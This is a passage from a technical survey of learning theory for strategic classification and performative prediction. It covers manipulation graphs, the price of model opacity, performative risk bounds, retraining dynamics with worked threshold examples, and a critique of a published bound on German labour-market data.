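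The guarantee is much weaker if no candidate graph is perfect. The learner then minimises a substitute loss that combines unexplained moves with the number of arrows, and the chosen graph can have up to 3Δ times the loss of the best candidate. More data does not reduce this factor. If Δ = 100 and the best candidate is wrong about 1% of agents, the bound is 3, which is useless because the loss is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

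In online learning, an unknown graph adds only about log K mistakes if the learner sees the true features before choosing each rule. If it sees them afterwards, there are cases with n graphs and n rules in which every deterministic learner makes at least n − 1 mistakes.

The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) summarises this work as essentially showing that every learnable class stays learnable when agents manipulate their data, but this holds only when Δ is finite. Filmus and colleagues' example of agents on a line shows that learnability can fail when Δ is infinite.

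### Agents with different abilities

A single manipulation graph gives the same options to all agents with the same features. But a student from a rich family may be able to retake a test many times, while an equally able student from a poor family cannot. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) lets each agent have its own set of possible reports, which the learner never sees. The learner cannot compute the strategic loss of a rule it has not deployed, so empirical risk minimisation is impossible. The paper assumes that the class has N rules, one of which makes no mistakes.

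Learning is still easy if each agent can move any distance up to a personal limit and the learner sees the agent's true features before deploying a rule. Suppose an applicant has a true score of 50 and the remaining candidate cutoffs are 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75. The learner deploys the middle one, 65. If it wrongly rejects the applicant, the applicant cannot gain 15 points. The perfect cutoff must be within the applicant's reach, which rules out 65, 70 and 75. If the learner wrongly accepts the applicant, the perfect cutoff must be out of reach, which rules out 55, 60 and 65. Each mistake removes at least half of the candidates, so a learner that starts with a million rules makes at most 19 mistakes.

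The sample size for a final rule with risk at most ε depends on what the learner sees:

| What the learner sees | Sample size, up to smaller factors |
|---|---|
| True features before it chooses each rule | (log N)/ε |
| True and reported features afterwards | (log N)²/ε, or N/ε if the final rule must belong to the class |
| Reported features only | Unknown, but N/ε for methods that learn only from mistakes |
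| Neither | N/ε |

In the second row, the learner does better with a final rule that is outside the class and accepts an agent if either of two rules in the class would.

These figures apply only when agents' options are limited by distance. If the sets of possible reports can have any shape, the learner may need about N/ε agents even with the most information. Knowing that an agent cannot satisfy one rule then doesn't help the learner predict whether the agent can satisfy another, so the learner can do little better than try the rules one at a time.

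### Agents who do not know the model

Some organisations hide their model to make it harder to game. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points out that people then try to infer the model, for example from the decisions their friends received. In Germany, a campaign collected people's data to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score. When people respond to a model they have inferred, the learner no longer knows which model that is. Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in error the price of opacity.

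Hiding the model can add a lot of error even if agents' estimates of it are very good. In the earlier threshold example, a published threshold of 0.70 makes no errors. Suppose the learner hides the threshold and agents think it is 0.69. Those with true scores between 0.50 and 0.69 report 0.69, and those between 0.69 and 0.70 report their true scores. The model rejects them all, for an error of 0.20, although the real and estimated thresholds disagree on only 1% of true scores. If agents think the threshold is 0.71, the error is only 0.01.

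Secrecy can also reduce error. A threshold of 0.50 has an error of 0.20 when published, but no error if agents believe it is 0.49. Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy raises the error whenever it changes the decisions on a share of agents more than twice the published model's error. Secrecy can correct only the published model's mistakes, so when it changes that many decisions, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections.

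In their simulation with normally distributed features, the price of opacity was about 0.5 when each agent had seen very few decisions. It was still about 0.3 at 100 decisions, even though agents' estimates were nearly perfect by then. In their simulation of responses for 20,222 loan applications from the lending platform Prosper, it fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4 when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. Applicants with few connections on the platform have fewer decisions to learn from, so secrecy can hurt them more.

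The ordinary bound applies again if the learner knows what estimate agents will form of each model it could choose. The loss is then a fixed function of true features, and Ghalme and colleagues prove a bound based on the VC dimension of the resulting effective classifiers. Without that knowledge, a larger sample of true features does not help the learner predict how agents will respond.

Shao, Xie and Yang also find that a deterministic learner can make more mistakes by hiding its model than by publishing it. When agents respond to a weighted average of past models, the number of mistakes can grow by a factor of order 1/(1 − γ) in some cases and the in-degree in others.

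### Predictions that change outcomes

Kirev and colleagues study a learner whose records predate the model but who knows how predictions will affect labels. If an example originally has a positive label with probability p, that probability becomes a₁p + a₂ when the model predicts a positive label and a₃p + a₄ when it predicts a negative one. In the earlier medical example, where a pessimistic prediction makes a disease more likely to progress, a₁ = 1 − a, a₂ = a, a₃ = 1 and a₄ = 0.

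The learner replaces the 0–1 loss on each record with these values:

| Prediction | Recorded label positive | Recorded label negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 − a₁ − a₂ | 1 − a₂ |
| Negative | a₃ + a₄ | a₄ |

Kirev and colleagues call the average of these values the performative empirical risk. It is an unbiased estimate of the deployed risk. For a positive prediction, for example, the two values average to 1 − a₂ − a₁p over the recorded labels, which is the chance that the label is negative after deployment.

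All four values lie between 0 and 1, so the Hoeffding bound for a finite class holds unchanged. For infinite classes, Kirev and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. They prove that every class with finite VC dimension remains learnable.

The effect on labels can even make the risk easier to estimate. Suppose a navigation app predicts which roads will be busy. Drivers avoid those roads, which halves each one's chance of being busy. They switch to the other roads, where the chance rises from p to 0.5p + 0.5. Every value in the table is then either 0.5 or 1. The range is half as wide as usual, so the learner needs only a quarter as many records, but no model can have a risk below 0.5.

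A model with low risk can also lead to bad outcomes. If a pessimistic prediction makes a disease certain to progress, a model that gives everyone this prediction is never wrong. In Kirev and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose as high as 100% when predictions had the strongest effects, because the model learned to predict labels that its own predictions made certain.

### An error that more records cannot remove

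Kirev and colleagues derive their lower bound of w/4 on the excess risk from two cases that produce identical records. Here w is the total length of the intervals known to contain the four parameters. For example, suppose everyone has the same features, half of the recorded labels are positive, a₂ = a₄ = 0.1 and a₃ = 0.9. The learner knows only that a₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8, so w = 0.2.

| True a₁ | Risk of predicting positive | Risk of predicting negative |
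|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The parameter a₁ has no effect until the learner deploys a model, so the records are the same in both cases. Any method must therefore choose the worse prediction with probability at least one half in one of them, which adds 0.05, or w/4, to the risk. (The printed proof swaps the two cases, but this does not affect the result.) A learner that uses the midpoints of the intervals has an excess risk of at most w, plus terms that shrink as the sample grows.

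Data from a deployed model can answer the question. If the learner predicts a positive label for 738 new people, it can estimate the risk of that prediction to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

### Reweighting the records

Kirev and colleagues' reweighting bound also covers models that change features. The learner weights each record by its density ratio (how common such an example is under the new model, relative to the original data), which gives an unbiased estimate of the deployed risk. The bound requires that anything with probability zero in the original data still has probability zero after deployment (absolute continuity), that no ratio exceeds a constant M, and that each ratio depends on the model only through its decision at that data point.

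The excess risk is then at most 2M times the Rademacher complexity of the class, plus (4 + 2√2) × M × √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.20 for M = 2 and 1.01 for M = 10.

Kirev and colleagues added the third assumption in a revised version, after an anonymous reviewer found an error in the first proof. The proof must show that the weighted losses are not much more varied than the models' decisions. Under the assumption, two models that make the same decisions on the sample also have the same weighted losses on it. Without it, such models could have different weights, and the weighted losses could be far more varied than the decisions.

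In the threshold example, agents who gather exactly at the threshold violate the first assumption. Suppose the learner has true scores, considers a threshold t between 0.50 and 0.70, and reweights anyway. Then agents who move get a weight of 0, everyone else gets a weight of 1, and no record represents the cluster at t. The estimated error is zero for every such threshold, but the true error is 0.70 − t.

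Less precise manipulation would not solve the problem. If agents overshoot the threshold by a random amount of up to 0.01, the cluster has a density, which is 21 times the original. But the first assumption still fails, because for any t below 0.70 the cluster includes some agents with negative labels, while the original data contain no negative labels above 0.50. The third assumption also fails, because a report of 0.605 passes thresholds of both 0.50 and 0.60, but the density ratio there is 1 when the threshold is 0.50 and 21 when it is 0.60.

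The third assumption rules out most strategic responses. The weights must average to 1 under every model because they describe a probability distribution. Consider two thresholds that disagree only on scores in a short interval. Their decisions outside the interval are the same, so their weights there are the same, and the total weight inside must also be the same, whether the model accepts or rejects those scores. If the class contains every threshold, this is true of every interval, so the distribution of reported scores must be the same under every threshold. The theorem then covers only cases where the threshold may affect the labels but not the distribution of reported scores.

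Kirev and colleagues' example of a strategic shift has this problem. Job candidates whom a model would reject prepare for the interview, which moves their features from one normal distribution to another. Suppose the original distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the new one has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the firm hires everyone who scores at least 0. Ignoring the effect on labels, the formula gives a probability of 0.50 to scores above 0 and 0.02 to scores below. The total is 0.52 instead of 1 because the formula does not count the candidates who improve enough to be hired.

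The third assumption is unnecessary for a finite class. If the learner knows all the ratios and none exceeds M, each weighted loss lies between 0 and M, and the union bound over N models gives a margin of M√(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)). With N = 100 models, n = 10,000 records, M = 2 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.041. A cover would extend the argument to an infinite class if the weighted losses changed gradually with the model, but they do not when agents stop at a threshold.

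## Retraining on responses to earlier models

A learner that cannot predict how agents will respond to a model can deploy one, record the responses and retrain. Whether the usual generalisation bounds still hold depends on whether it draws a fresh sample of agents in each round, pools the records from all rounds, or keeps observing the same agents as they respond to successive models.

### A fresh sample in each round

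The earlier rounds determine ω̂ₜ, the model for round t. Given those rounds, the new agents' reports are independent draws from D(ω̂ₜ), the distribution that ω̂ₜ induces, so Hoeffding's inequality holds conditionally on the past. For any one candidate model, the conditional probability that its average loss in round t differs from its expected loss on D(ω̂ₜ) by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

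With M candidate models and R rounds, the union bound gives a total failure probability of at most 2MR exp(−2nε²). For 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with n = 10,000 new agents per round, the 95% margin ε is 0.020 for one round and 0.023 for eleven. The bound requires new agents in each round. If rejected applicants reapply, they are not independent draws, because the learner has already used their features to choose the model.

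As before, the expected loss on D(ω̂ₜ) is the strategic risk only for ω̂ₜ itself.

### Retraining on the threshold problem

In the earlier threshold problem, applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 0.5, and they can raise their reported score by up to 0.2 to get accepted. The university starts with a threshold of 0.50. After each round, it considers thresholds in steps of 0.01 and switches to the one with the lowest error on the latest records, keeping the current threshold if it ties for the lowest. We ignore sampling error for now.

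As before, 0.51 looks best on the records from 0.50. Once the university deploys it, agents gather at 0.51, and on these new records 0.52 looks best. It rejects the whole cluster at 0.51, which is almost entirely unqualified, and errs on only 2% of agents. The university keeps climbing in this way:

| Round | Threshold | Error on the previous round's records | Error once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
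| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a threshold of 0.60, half of the cluster is qualified. Raising the threshold to 0.61 would reject the whole cluster and increase the error on the records to 0.11, so retraining stops at 0.60, with an error of 0.10. A threshold of 0.70 would have no error if deployed, but retraining can't detect this from the records, because its error on them is 0.20.

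More data does not help. The closest decisions on this path are between errors of 0.10 and 0.11, so about 214,000 new agents per round are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that the university follows the path exactly and stops at 0.60.

All eleven thresholds from 0.60 to 0.70 are stopping points, so the result depends on where the university starts. Starting at 0.65, it would stay there, with an error of 0.05. Starting at 0.75, it would drop to 0.50, which has no errors on the records from 0.75, and then climb to 0.60 again.

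The university could instead try each threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 and compare the errors after deployment. With 10,000 new agents for each of the 21 thresholds, the margin is 0.018, so the threshold it chose would have an error at most 0.037 above the best. But it would have to deploy some bad thresholds along the way, and with many weights instead of one threshold, it would have far too many models to try.

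### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the distribution it induces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each model faces its own induced distribution. In symbols, ω is

- stable if E[ℓ(ω; z)] ≤ E[ℓ(ω′; z)] for every ω′, with z drawn from D(ω) on both sides;
- optimal if E[ℓ(ω; z)] ≤ E[ℓ(ω′; z′)] for every ω′, with z drawn from D(ω) and z′ from D(ω′).

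In strategic classification, the optimal model is the one with the lowest strategic risk. The threshold 0.60 is stable but not optimal, while 0.70 is both stable and optimal.

An optimal model need not be stable either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin with a feature X that is either 1 or −1. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, and the true probability is 0.5 + (0.2 + 0.1θ)X, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling. With squared loss, retraining replaces θ by 0.2 + 0.1θ. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.22, then 0.222, and approaches the stable value of about 0.2222. The optimal value is 0.25, which makes the predictions slightly too extreme but the coin more predictable. Its expected loss is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 at the stable value.

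Retraining converges if the response is weak enough, as measured by its sensitivity s. The earlier definition of s can be written as

W₁(D(ω), D(ω′)) ≤ s‖ω − ω′‖,

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein-1 distance. For the earlier quadratic cost with g = 1 and α = 2, s is at most 0.25.

Suppose also that the loss is strongly convex in ω with modulus γ, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the data or in ω. Replacing the deployed model ω by ω′ then changes the gradient of the risk by at most βs‖ω − ω′‖. By strong convexity, the minimiser moves by at most this bound divided by γ, much as strong concavity limited the movement of the Nash equilibrium, so the models trained on the two distributions differ by at most (sβ/γ)‖ω − ω′‖. If s < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at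 most sβ/γ.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. For example, let the loss be (y − θ)² and the outcome 1 + sθ, so that β = γ and retraining replaces θ with 1 + sθ. With s = 0.5, θ converges to 2, but with s = 1 it grows by 1 every round and never converges. In their simulations with credit data, retraining converged when features were hard to change and oscillated when they were easy to change. The theorem does not cover the threshold problem because the 0–1 loss is neither smooth nor strongly convex, so that problem can have eleven stable thresholds.

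Even under these conditions, the learner reaches the stable model, not the optimal one. The two are at most 2Ls/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. Retraining is therefore a reasonable substitute for minimising strategic risk when agents respond weakly, but this bound is of little use when they respond strongly.

### How much data retraining needs

With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues require s < γ/(2β), which leaves room for sampling error. If the learner draws a number of new agents of order

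(1/(sε))^ν × log(t/δ)

in round t, its models eventually come within ε of the stable model and stay there, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ν is the number of dimensions of the data, counting the label. The logarithm of t lets the guarantee cover an unlimited number of rounds.

The exponent ν makes the sample size large. The proof requires the whole sample to be close to the distribution in earth mover's distance, which shrinks only as n^(−1/ν). With ten features and a label, halving ε multiplies the sample size by 2¹¹ = 2,048, compared with 4 under Hoeffding's inequality. Learning does not require more data when agents respond less, although the formula seems to imply that it does. A response with sensitivity s also satisfies the definition for any larger value, so the learner can insert any such value below γ/(2β) into the formula.

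The trained model can be accurate long before the sample resembles the whole distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, prove a central limit theorem for retraining with fresh samples. Let ωₜ be the model that the learner would have in round t if every sample were unlimited. For large n, √n(ω̂ₜ − ωₜ) is approximately normal with mean zero, so the error shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. Its covariance Vₜ follows the rule

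Vₜ₊₁ = J Vₜ Jᵀ + Σₜ,

where Σₜ comes from sampling in the latest round and J is the derivative of the newly trained model with respect to the deployed one. The first term is inherited error: a mistake in one model changes the data for the next.

Suppose the outcome in the example above is 1 + sθ plus noise of variance σ². After one round, V = σ². Over many rounds, V rises to σ²/(1 − s²), which is 1.33σ² for s = 0.5 and 5.3σ² for s = 0.9. A 95% interval that ignores the error inherited from earlier rounds would be right about 91% of the time for s = 0.5 and 61% for s = 0.9.

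Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) extend this work in a paper also called *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. They simulated a lending market with 2,000 new borrowers per round. They found that ignoring the inherited error affected how often the intervals were right when feedback was stronger, but made almost no difference when it was mild.

To get an interval for the stable model, Li and colleagues widen the interval for ωₜ by a bound on the distance from ωₜ to the stable model. This bound shrinks by the factor sβ/γ in each round. They estimate J by also deploying slightly altered versions of the model, one for each weight. A company could do this by charging slightly different prices in different local markets.

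These intervals are large-sample approximations, so they don't replace a bound that holds for every n. They also require the distribution of reports to change smoothly with the model. Gao and colleagues assume a density that is positive for every possible report under every model, which rules out agents who stop exactly at a threshold and leave a gap below it.

### Pooling the rounds

Using only the latest round seems wasteful, but pooled records are not independent, as explained earlier. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality handles this kind of dependence. For each agent, take the loss minus its expected value given everything that happened before that agent arrived. These differences have mean zero given the past, which makes their running total a martingale. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the average of N differences satisfies

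P(|average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

The proof changes only the step of Hoeffding's argument that uses independence. Given the past, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of the last factor in the product by e^(λ²/8). Replacing that factor with its bound, then repeating the step for each earlier agent in reverse order, gives the same bound as for independent losses.

The inequality estimates the average of the conditional expected losses. For a fixed candidate ω, this average is the expected loss of ω on the mixture of all the distributions the learner has induced so far, not its loss on agents who respond to ω.

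For example, suppose the university pools 10,000 records from the threshold 0.50 with 10,000 from 0.51. The threshold 0.51 has an error of 0.01 on the first set and 0.19 on the second, so its pooled error is within 0.01 of 0.10 with 95% confidence, but its error once deployed is 0.19. The threshold 0.52 has the lowest pooled error, 0.02, but an error of 0.18 once deployed. Pooling also slows the university's move to higher thresholds, because old records continue to raise their pooled error. With equally large rounds and no sampling error, the university first deploys 0.60 in round 28 instead of round 11, and stops there as before.

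Pooled rounds estimate one quantity well, the learner's performance so far. If the average includes only each agent's loss under the model in use when that agent arrived, the inequality compares this average loss with the average strategic risk of the deployed models. Over the eleven rounds in the table, that average risk is 0.15, and 1,000 agents per round are enough to estimate it to within 0.013. This works even if the learner updates its model after every agent.

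When the form of the agents' response is known, a learner has less need to deploy models repeatedly because it can estimate deployed risk from data that predate the model, as Kirev and colleagues do.

### One sample that keeps responding

The conditional argument fails when the learner follows the same n agents through every round, because the learner chose the second model using data from the agents who now respond to it.

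Uniform convergence can still bound the estimate's error if each agent's report depends only on its own true features and the current model. For each pair of deployed and candidate models, the candidate's loss is then a fixed function of the agent's true features and label, even if the learner doesn't know that function. M models form M² pairs, and a union bound can cover them all in advance. With 10,000 agents and 101 thresholds, the margin is 0.025 for any number of rounds. If reports also depend on earlier models, the union bound has to cover every possible sequence of models, and the margin after ten rounds is 0.052.

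This argument covers other agents who respond in the same way as the sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well the model works for a population that does not respond, or whose response the learner has not seen. Their example is a route-planning app that a company tests on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area.

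They assume that the data lie in a bounded set of diameter B, and that

- the loss is strongly convex in the model;
- the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, and its gradient also changes at a limited rate;
- the response is jointly sensitive: the new data move by at most s times the change in the previous data plus s times the change in the model.

The first two conditions imply that the trained model moves by at most some constant K per unit change in the data. Let m be the largest number of sampled agents whose data change in any one round. For the model from the T-th round of training, the excess risk on the original, unresponsive population is at most the sum of three terms, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

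- *Sampling:* L × (ln(C₁/δ)/(C₂n))^(1/ν), where C₁ and C₂ are constants.
- *Response:* L × K × A × (m/n)^(1/p) × B, where A is the growth factor and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance.
- *Complexity:* a term that depends on how varied the class of models is and shrinks as 1/√n.

The response term shrinks with n only if the share m/n of agents who respond also shrinks. With p = 2, a share of 1% still contributes a factor of 0.1. Rodemann and colleagues see this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

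The growth factor is A = 1 + q + … + q^(T−2), with q = s(1 + K). For K = 2 and s = 0.2, A never exceeds 2.5, but for s = 0.5 it reaches 113 by T = 11. Strategic agents can easily push q above 1. If each agent adds the same shift to its last report, the distance between two data sets stays the same, so s must be at least 1 and A grows exponentially. Agents who jump to a threshold have no finite s. For example, under a threshold of 0.50, an agent at 0.29 stays there and one at 0.30 moves to 0.50.

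Because A grows with T, the bound is lowest for the first model, which is trained before anyone has responded. That makes sense for a population that never responds. Rodemann and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a population that does respond, but in that case a lower bound need not mean a better model. In the threshold problem, for example, the first model has an error of 0.20 once deployed, and retraining halves that error.

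### When the population also responds

In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues describe, both groups respond to the model, but the sample's responses make its predictions more accurate while the population's make them less accurate. San Francisco drivers might follow the app and make its forecasts come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The average loss is then too low on the sample and too high in the population, and the two errors add up.

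But their own assumptions rule this out in large samples. Joint sensitivity applies to any two sets of data, including the sample and the population. If both face the same model, the distance between them after responding is at most s times the distance before. That earlier distance shrinks to zero as n grows, so the gap between their losses does too, whatever share responds. The worst case can persist only if the population follows a different response map from the sample. This could happen if the test group differs from everyone else, but then the sample can't show how the population will respond.

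Rodemann and colleagues also use the sample to estimate the share of the population that responds, and suggest pooling this estimate over rounds. Their proof treats the rounds as independent, but if the same people respond every time, pooling ten rounds gives no better an estimate than using one.

### The German job seekers

Rodemann and colleagues apply the bound to German labour-market records, as an illustration only. Job centres may use predictions of long-term unemployment to assign training, which changes whether people find work. The sample has n = 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom m = 1,816 (3%) changed at least one feature within 14 days. The records don't show what any model predicted, so m includes people whose features changed for any reason.

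The paper reports that, with 95% confidence, the expected loss of a model retrained once exceeds its training loss by at most 0.01 + 0.29 = 0.3 nats, the units of logistic loss. The figures in the appendix do not support this claim.

The first number is the sampling term, which the appendix calculates as 0.0175 using an exponent of 1/2. That exponent matches the 1/p printed in the corollary, with p = 2, but the theorem and the corollary's proof use 1/ν. With the appendix's value of ν = 4, the term is 0.20. It rises to 0.32 if the label is counted as a dimension, as it is in the paper's definition of ν. Both 0.20 and 0.32 also depend on the appendix's choice of C₁ = C₂ = 1.

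The second number is the response term, given in the appendix as 5/3 × √(m/n). The corollary's formula for one round of responses is L × B × √(m/n). With the appendix's values of L = B = √5, the factor is 5 instead of 5/3, and the term is 0.87. The total is then at least 1.07 nats, which is higher than the loss of 0.69 for a model that gives everybody a 50% chance.

Even 1.07 may be too low, because the appendix derives L from how fast the loss changes with the weights, whereas the theorem requires how fast it changes with the data. For logistic loss, the latter rate can be almost as large as the norm of the weight vector, which can reach about 2,236 under the appendix's limits. A usable bound would require a much tighter limit on the weights.
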